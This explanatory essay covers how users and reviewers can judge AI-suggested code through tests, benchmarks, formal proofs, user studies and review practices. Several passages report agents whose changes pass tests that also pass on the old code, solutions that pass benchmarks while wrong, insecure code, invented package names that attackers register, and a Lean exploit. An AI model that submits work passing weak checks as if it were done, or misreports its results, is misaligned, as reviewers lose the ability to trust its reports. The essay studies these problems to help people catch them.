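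Most definitions of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something, which would exclude language models if they have no intentions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests keeping these definitions and treating a model *as if* it were a human testifier, as scientists do when they reason by analogy. This involves listing how a model does and doesn't resemble a human informant, then carrying over only the conclusions that depend on the resemblances. Goldman's advice about track records applies to models because it depends on how often a source is right, not on what the source intends. Pritchard's example of the creationist teacher doesn't carry over, because it involves pupils who feel betrayed by a person.

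A reader could apply the method by imagining the model as an acquaintance who has read almost everything, seldom remembers where, rarely admits to not knowing, and loses nothing by being wrong. She would happily ask him the name of a type of roof, but would look up a drug dose no matter what he said. The analogy breaks down when she wants a second opinion, because two models have probably learned from many of the same pages, while two well-read acquaintances have usually led different lives and read different books.

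## What running and testing suggested code reveals

A person who gets code from a model can run it, so she doesn't have to either trust the model or understand the code. Running it gives her evidence beyond the answer's form, so step 2 of the argument no longer applies to her. How much she learns depends on the check, but she often needs no expertise to use the evidence. For example, if the program stops with an error, she knows it has failed even if she doesn't understand the message.

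The table puts the usual checks in rough order of how much they rule out.

| Check | What it rules out | A mistake that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Text that breaks the language's grammar, such as a missing bracket | `a.copy(deep=True)`, which uses an option that lists don't have |
| Type checking | Operations that don't suit the kind of value they are applied to | A misspelled file name |
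| Running once | Crashes and visibly wrong results on one input | `b = a`, which seems to copy a list until somebody changes `b` |
| Test suite | Wrong results on every input the tests try | A failure on an input nobody thought of |
| Comparison with an existing program | Any difference from the old program on the inputs tried | A mistake that both programs make |
| Formal proof | Any input that violates a precise statement of what the program should do | A statement that doesn't say what the user meant |

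In a language such as Rust, the compiler parses and type-checks a program before it can run. Python checks only the grammar in advance, so type checking needs a separate tool.

### A mistake that running once misses

Suppose the woman with the customer record asks for a function that removes blank entries from a list of names. The model suggests:

```python
def remove_blanks(names):
    for name in names:
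        if name == "":
            names.remove(name)
    return names
```

This reads almost like an English instruction to go through the names and remove any that are blank. It parses, passes a type checker, and turns `["Ann", "", "Bob"]` into `["Ann", "Bob"]`. But if she gives it `["Ann", "", "", "Bob"]`, one of the blanks remains.

Python keeps its place in the list by counting. It finds a blank in second position and removes it, so everything after it moves up one place. The other blank is now second, but Python goes on to the third position, where it finds Bob. This test catches the mistake:

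```python
assert remove_blanks(["Ann", "", "", "Bob"]) == ["Ann", "Bob"]
```

`assert` stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. Changing the second line of the function to `for name in names.copy():` fixes the bug, because Python then loops over a copy that stays the same while the original shrinks.

She could have found this mistake without knowing any of that, just by trying some odd lists, such as an empty one, one with only blanks, and one with two blanks in a row. She doesn't need to know Python to judge the results, only what she wants done with her customers' names.

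### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 80 of them right, and a test suite passes every right program and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Then 80 right programs and 6 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 93 percent chance of being right. If a second suite passes every right program and 70 percent of the wrong ones, 14 wrong programs pass and the chance is only 85 percent. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 3.3 with the first suite and 1.4 with the second. The woman needed more than 90 percent before using a line of code on her only customer record, so only the first suite would be good enough for her.

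A test suite can be as weak as the second one if the same model writes the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. Suppose some of the woman's blank entries contain a single space. A model that takes "blank" to mean `""` will write a function that leaves those entries in. It will also test the function only on completely empty entries, so the tests will pass even though her file still has gaps.

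Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had each model attempt each programming task ten times and kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to detect. They then asked the same model for tests. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty program caught 14 percent of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, caught 25 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests didn't make up for having seen the code.

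Both sets of tests ran at least 95 percent of the lines in the programs, on average, so most of the faults they missed were in code they had run. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result the fault affects, though programmers often use the share of lines run, called coverage, to measure how thorough tests are.

If tests miss 86 or 75 percent of faults, passing them would raise a user's confidence that the code is correct from 80 percent to only 82 or 84 percent. These faults were unusually hard to find, so the same models' tests would probably catch more of an ordinary mix of faults. A user who wants tests from a model is still better off asking for them in a new conversation and pasting in her original request without the code.

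*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had made to speed up software and that the projects had accepted. Of 30 accepted changes, 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. Passing such a test is no evidence that the change works, because the test passes either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). Running a new test on the old code first, where it should fail, guards against this.

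### Solutions that pass and are still wrong

Much of the evidence on what tests miss comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model must change the project's code so that it passes tests written by the developers who originally solved the problem. Most of these tests were written to confirm one particular solution, so they may not catch mistakes the developers never made.

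In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 solutions that had passed the existing tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They used language models to write wrong solutions that passed every existing test, and then to write new tests that those solutions failed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' solutions, about one in five.

One problem involved sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five solutions passed this test but would fail if the password were stored as a number, because they don't convert it to text.

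The top agent's score fell from 78.8 percent to 62.2 percent under the stronger tests. If those tests are correct, 37.8 percent of its solutions were wrong, including 16.6 percent that had passed the developers' original tests. The original tests therefore missed about 44 percent of this agent's wrong solutions. A solution that passed them had a 79 percent chance of being right, compared with 62 percent for all of the agent's solutions.

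Changes the user didn't ask for may be a clue that a solution is wrong, so users have some reason to check them more closely. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4 percent of the solutions it judged certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes in what the program does.

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are stricter than the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written solutions without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. After allowing for this strictness, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

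Some of those solutions didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to people who will maintain the code for years but much less to someone who wants to clean up one list. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get.

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists faults that include tests requiring details the instructions never mentioned and tests passing incomplete solutions. Suppose the suite with the 30 percent miss rate also failed one right program in ten. Of the 100 programs, 8 right ones and 14 wrong ones would fail, so a failing program would still have a 36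 percent chance of being right. A user whose program fails a model's test should therefore check whether the test matches what she wanted.

Mistakes that survive both tests and review may leave few visible signs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 changes by AI agents after projects had accepted them. The odds that an AI change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same projects. When they were accepted, the changes that would need fixing looked much like the rest.

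### Security flaws in working code

Tests usually check whether a program does what its user wants, so they can miss security flaws that appear only when someone attacks it. A website that lets customers upload files might handle every ordinary file correctly and still let a specially made one overwrite the site's own code.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from 150 real security flaws. The instructions described what the program should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The best of six agents, running Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1 percent of the tasks. Its code worked on about 90 percent, so roughly seven in ten of its working programs were vulnerable.

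In one task, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to write a program that imports uploaded data. The agent ran 33 checks on its own work, and the program passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked. But the program failed all four security tests because it read the files with a standard tool that also runs instructions hidden in them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same tool.

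Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents, adding one sentence to ask for code that was secure as well as working. The table gives the results as percentages of all tasks.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

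Adding the reminder takes a user almost no effort, and it nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It helped least with flaws that depend on a decision the instructions leave open, such as which data to keep private. Without the reminder, the six agents together avoided leaking such data in less than 1 percent of attempts.

Programmers had already made a security mistake in every one of these tasks, and the researchers favoured hard cases, so the figures overstate how often ordinary code is vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) also found exploitable flaws in more than 70 percent of working code, again on tasks built to test security. Whether a flaw matters depends on who can reach the program. If the woman runs `remove_blanks` on her own file on her own computer, there is probably nobody to attack it, but anyone could reach a form on her website.

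### Packages that don't exist

Programs often rely on packages, pieces of code that other people publish and a programmer installs by name. Models sometimes invent these names. In research published in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models, all now old, write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open models didn't exist. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43 percent of the invented names came up every time.

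An invented package is normally one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because the installation fails. But if a model invents the same name repeatedly, an attacker can predict the name and register it. The installation then succeeds and may run the attacker's code. In a demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had invented, and people downloaded the empty package more than 30,000 times in three months.

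Running the code is therefore the wrong way to check an unfamiliar package. It is safer to look for the package's name in the documentation of a project she already trusts than in the public catalogue, where a listing shows only that somebody has registered the name.

### Comparing with a program that already works

Someone writing a test has to know the right result. A *port*, a rewrite of a program in another language, is unusually easy to check because the original program can supply that result for as many inputs as the tester wants.

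*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, finished the port in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged. On one operating system, they compared actual and expected results nearly 1.4 million times. Soon after the full suite first ran, 972 test files were failing, and two days later only 23 were. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were really running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any, which could have hidden failures.

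Besides the tests, two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They had instructions to find faults, and saw the changes but not the reasoning of the copy that made them. They caught some mistakes in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made Bun free the same memory twice.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. In Zig, for example, Bun added a file to a list inside an `assert`, which always runs. The Rust version did this inside a `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of the version that goes to users, so the feature worked only for developers. A reader comparing the two lines could easily have taken their similarity as a sign that the translation was right.

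A port can also match the old program and still be wrong. The new version fixed 128 faults that were still in the last Zig release, which a perfect copy would have kept. One test failed because the port was better. The test passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 layers of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully.

### Answers that a small program can check

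Multiplying 83 by 97 shows whether they are factors of 8,051, no matter who or what suggested them. The same method works for numbers with hundreds of digits, although finding their factors can take years of computing. Because this check never passes a wrong answer, an answer that passed would be certain even if the model were wrong 99 times in 100.

Mathematical proofs can come close to this. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which AI had written in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the community certified it as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

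- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several independent checkers accept every step of the proof.

These checkers are far smaller than the proof. Every Lean proof has to pass Lean's own checker, called the kernel. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in the kernel and in other checkers. One safeguard is to use several checkers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Another is Breitner's own checker, `con-leche`, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. It accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland reports in *Verification files for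 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that another independent checker also accepted the proof, in less than half an hour.

A green tick in Lean isn't enough by itself to show that a proof is valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of invalid proof that Lean appeared to accept. For one unusual input, Lean's definition of a text-cutting function returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be derived from that contradiction.

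The trick worked only if Lean accepted the compiler's results without checking them, and Lean lists that as an extra assumption. The Riemann proof ran on a version of Lean with the same bug, but Sutherland's checks show that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions, so it can't have used this trick.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

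A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader could easily have assumed so on seeing that a paper came with checked code. Checking the statement can also be a lot of work. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib.

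The same method works for software. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Lean* that, in early 2026, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The translation passed its test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, the company's system for deciding who may do what. They then run the model and the real program on the same inputs to see whether the two agree.

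For `remove_blanks`, the woman might ask for a proof that the result never contains a blank. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy that, even though it drops every customer's name. She could add that every other name must stay, in the original order. The corrected function meets both conditions, but it also removes the blanks from the list she gave it. If she minds that, she would have to add to the statement that the function must leave that list unchanged.

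## How programmers judge suggested code in practice

Even a test that catches nine mistakes in ten helps only if the programmer runs it. The first studies of how people handle suggested code date from when coding assistants were new and their models were much weaker than today's.

### What readers missed in early ChatGPT answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow. They checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and other sources, and found at least one error in 52 percent of the answers. Some of these answers may still have solved the problem, since a single wrong sentence was enough to count. Of the code errors, 48 percent were wrong logic, 39 percent involved misused or nonexistent functions, and only 2 percent were syntax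 errors.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They had 20 minutes each and could run code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow. They failed to recognise 39 percent of the wrong answers, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35 percent of the time.

Seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, logical-sounding explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Four liked its polite, well-organised language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Articulate writing seems to have persuaded participants mostly when answers were hard to check, since they often missed errors that they could have found only by running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

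These percentages rest on very little data. Twelve participants gave 56 pairs of ratings on answers to only eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the questions wrongly, so perhaps 35 of the pairs were for wrong answers. With so few, the miss rate for similar programmers could be anywhere from about 25 to 55 percent, and the range widens further because participants were rating the same five wrong answers.

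Kabir and colleagues also report that 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers people preferred were wrong, but this doesn't show that errors made answers more appealing. About 63 percent of ChatGPT answers picked at random would have been wrong, and with only about 20 such preferences, chance could explain the difference. Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed. The researchers found no significant link between missing errors and knowing the topic, but with twelve people, they could have detected only a strong one.

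Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81 percent of the time, going by its formal language, layout and length. Most of its answers were wrong, and the human answers had been good enough for the person who asked, so a reader in this experiment who distrusted whatever looked machine-written would have done fairly well. That strategy doesn't help someone who gets all her answers from a model.

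GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its 52 percent error rate is a poor guide to current models. In the security tests by Wu and colleagues, the best agent of 2026 wrote working code for about nine tasks in ten. Readers may not have improved as much as the models. But if they still miss 39 percent of wrong answers, and only one answer in ten is wrong, they will be fooled about 4 times in 100, compared with 20 at the old error rate.

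### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could use only the web. Those with the assistant produced secure code less often on four of the five tasks.

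One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The assistant often wrote code that pasted the name straight into a database command. This works for ordinary names, but anyone who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant submitted code open to this attack, compared with one of the 14 people without the assistant.

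On every task, people with the assistant rated their own code as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who trusted it more tended to write less secure code. On a task about restricting a program to one folder, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure solutions. Most of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

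Programmers who checked the code could still miss a flaw if they used the wrong kind of check. One participant received message-signing code that stopped with an error because a line was missing. The participant added the line, wrote tests, and submitted the code after they passed. The code was insecure, but the tests had shown only that it signed messages.

When Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks and allowed for differences in experience, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The size of the effect may also depend on the programming language. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment in C in which people with an assistant made only about 10 percent more security errors. Perry and colleagues found no clear difference in their own C task. The 2024 paper also cites a 2023 replication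 in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5 percent with an older assistant to 27.3 percent.

Newer models write working code far more often than Codex did, but Wu and colleagues found that most of the working programs in their deliberately hard tests were still vulnerable. They tested agents without human users, so their results don't show whether people still trust code from today's agents too much. The reminder to write secure code helped in those tests, but someone has to remember to add it.

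### What programmers say they trust

Stack Overflow (2026) surveyed people on how much they trust the output of AI tools in their work. The table shows the answers from 14,304 people.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
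| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most common answer is that people trust AI output they can verify, which means they rely largely on the check. Together with those who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, they make up 64 percent of respondents. This is close to what decision theory recommends, which is to check output when that takes little effort and skip the check when a mistake would do little harm.

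Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys can't show whether trust in AI tools rose, because they used different questions. In 2025 the options were degrees of trust and distrust in the tools' accuracy, and 33 percent of people trusted it while 46 percent distrusted it. In 2026 the four answers that began "I trust it" added up to 87 percent, which Stack Overflow calls a huge increase on the year before. A programmer who runs everything models write because she thinks they are often wrong would have counted as distrustful in 2025 and could count as trusting in 2026 without having changed her mind or habits.

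According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), people who develop with AI use it mainly to write code in areas they already know (67 percent) and to find bugs (61 percent). Only 20 percent use it to release software or to run and repair systems that customers depend on. So most say they use AI where they can best spot a mistake, and few say they use it where a mistake would do the most damage. These figures are self-reported.

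### Does checking use up the time saved?

Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers carry out 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* recounts that forecasts of the speed gain ranged from 24 to 40 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR attributed the slowdown partly to the extra work of reviewing and correcting suggestions.

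METR started a larger experiment that August, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

METR's estimates of the time saved are also probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours either way and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, AI appears to save nothing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity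 experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a saving of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, but describes its figures as very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR (2026) has since had a model read the records of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, and the researcher treats them as rough upper limits. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some of the tasks people do faster with AI are ones they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR's own staff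 gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

AP (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic as a whole was developing its AI systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly people check code, and outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

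Other experiments have mostly found that AI saves time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites one that found a 56 percent gain for programmers writing a small web server, and three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) mentions less favourable results, including some experiments in which people spent considerable time verifying what the AI had written. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) reviewed this literature and counted 187 measures of productivity, of which a single study typically uses five. Wittig concludes that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one simple answer for every setting.

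Beginners may gain more speed than experts, but studies disagree. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the 26 percent gain as concentrated among junior developers, with little or none for senior developers who knew their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers gained most, but in its own study junior and senior engineers gained about equally. All these studies count completed work, and that count rises even if a beginner finishes more tasks partly by accepting mistakes an expert would have caught.

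### Review time in a company that doubled its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of changes each engineer got into the shared code. The developers reached it ten months later, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-written.

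The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They credit AI with raising output about one and a half times. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 percent in projects begun since 2022, but only about 12 percent in older ones. That difference is statistically significant, and it may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, did so poorly in 2025.

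After the target was set, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers also wrote about 9 percent more comments on them, but didn't send them back for more rounds of revision. The 20 percent is calendar time, including hours when a change sat in somebody's queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. This also wasn't an experiment, and the AI-written changes may have been harder to understand for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

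### Three people with the same line of code

How much a suggestion is worth depends on who receives it and what she can do with it. Imagine a shop that keeps its customers in a table of 400 rows. Somebody asks a model to remove the duplicates, and it suggests a line that uses pandas, the library for handling tables:

```python
customers = customers.drop_duplicates(subset="email")
```

This line keeps the first row for each email address and deletes the others. Eleven of the deleted rows are duplicates. But 30 customers have no email address, and pandas treats missing addresses as equal, so the line keeps one of these customers and deletes the other 29. It also deletes Mrs Shah, who shares an address with her husband. In all, it deletes 41 rows, 30 of which should have stayed.

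The shop's owner has never programmed and has no tests. The line contains the words "drop", "duplicates" and "email", which match her request, so reading it gives her no reason to doubt it. If the model gets 80 percent of such requests right, she should be about 80 percent confident in the line. That is a lot to learn about code she couldn't have written, but it isn't enough to justify running the line on her only copy of the data.

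She should copy the file, run the line on the copy and count the rows. She expected to lose about a dozen, so when she sees that 41 are gone, she will know something is wrong. She can then ask the model to list the deleted rows and look through them. She doesn't need to know Python for any of this, and she is the person most likely to notice that Mrs Shah is missing.

**A beginner with good tests.** Her new assistant can't program either, but his predecessor left a set of tests with a small table of invented customers, two of whom have no email address. He runs the tests, and one fails because a customer is missing. Within seconds he knows that the line is wrong and roughly why. He should give the failure to the model rather than try to judge the line himself. The model replies:

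```python
missing = customers["email"].isna()
repeated = customers.duplicated(subset="email")
customers = customers[missing | ~repeated]
```

This version keeps a row if its address is missing or hasn't appeared before, and it passes the tests. If one wrong program in ten passes the tests, a program that passes at the first attempt has a 98 percent chance of being right. One that passes at the second attempt deserves less confidence, because the earlier failure suggests that the request is harder than most and each new attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. This program still deletes Mrs Shah, but the tests don't catch the error because the invented customers don't include a couple with a shared address. Before he uses it, the assistant should check that the model hasn't altered the tests, keep a copy of the table, and ask the owner what kinds of customer the tests leave out.

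**An expert in the codebase.** The programmer who built the shop's system remembers that customers who order by phone often give no email address, so she sees the first problem as soon as she reads the original line. She learns almost nothing from the line because she could have typed it herself, so it can only save her time. In a large old program, she might have to trace a change through dozens of files to check it, so writing it herself could be just as quick.

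She should correct the line, run the tests anyway, and add a test for whatever she noticed that they didn't cover, so that the assistant can catch the same mistake next time without her. She may well overlook Mrs Shah too, because she knows the code better than the owner does but doesn't know the customers as well.

### Code that nobody reads

All three of these people can at least look at the suggestion. Agents now write so much code that often nobody looks at it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes roughly tripled between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, so the number that went in without human review grew about ninefold.

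The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 percent to 21 percent, while reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment throughout the period. A reviewer who approves a change silently may have read it carefully or just clicked a button. The approval is evidence that the change is right only to the extent that the reviewer would have objected to a wrong one, and a reviewer with twice as many changes to review is probably less likely to object.

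Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19 percent of changes to 84 percent by the end. They may catch many errors, but an AI reviewer is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss many faults and give little information about how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers also can't undo a faulty change until someone notices the fault. In the open-source projects covered by *Who Finishes the Job?*, however, AI-written changes needed later fixes more often than human-written ones.

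When people can't read all the code, they can still read the agents' instructions and how their work is tested. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need almost 1,800 hours, most of a working year, to read a program as long as the original Bun. Sumner's agents rewrote it in 11 days, and he relied mainly on existing tests that he had reason to trust.

Most new programs have no such tests, so somebody has to decide what the program should do before an agent's work can be checked against it. For the shop, the instruction might be that every customer in the old table must appear exactly once in the new one. The owner can judge whether that instruction is right, even though she can't read the code. To turn it into a test, somebody has to say when two rows describe the same customer, which the original request didn't specify. If someone asked the owner whether a shared email address is enough,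 she would probably think of the Shahs. Reviewing the specification could therefore catch a mistake that both the assistant's tests and the programmer's reading missed.

Reviewers can also choose which code to read. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a month, and a reviewer has time to read 100 properly and catches 60 percent of the mistakes in them. A hundred of the changes affect payments, where 2 percent are wrong and a mistake costs £1,000. Of the others, 5 percent are wrong, but a mistake costs only £20. Reading the payment changes saves the company £1,200 a month on average, while reading 100 of the others catches more mistakes but saves only £60. She might still read a few of the others at random to notice if their error rate rises. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look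 at.

### Who answers for the mistakes?

An agent loses nothing when it deletes Mrs Shah's record, so the loss has to fall on people. It could fall on the person who asked for the code, the person who approved it, the company that employs them, the model's developer or the customer.

Kabir and colleagues object to placing too much of the burden of catching errors on users. They argue that if people get a correct answer only by wording their question well, responsibility for the model's errors shifts to the user. They also found ChatGPT's one-line warning about inaccuracies inadequate and wanted each answer to show how uncertain it was. That would help beginners most, since they have the fewest other ways to tell whether an answer is right. But some of the checking still falls to users, because they can know things the model's developer can't, such as that their shop has 30 customers without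 email addresses.

Managers in a company who double the number of changes a reviewer must check, and who measure success by how many are accepted, largely determine how carefully she can read, even though she is the obvious person to blame because her name is on the approval. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output.

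How much a programmer checks also depends on who pays for mistakes. In the earlier example of the customer record, a right line of code saved £10 and a wrong one cost £90, so it was worth using unchecked only if it had more than a 90 percent chance of being right. Suppose a freelancer does the job. He keeps the £10 if the line works, but if it fails he loses only £5 worth of time apologising, and the customer bears the other £85. His threshold is 5 ÷ 15, or 33 percent. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, he gains £7 on average by using the line unchecked, while his customer loses £17. If he had to cover the whole loss, his threshold would return to 90 percent, and he would have a reason to run a test first.
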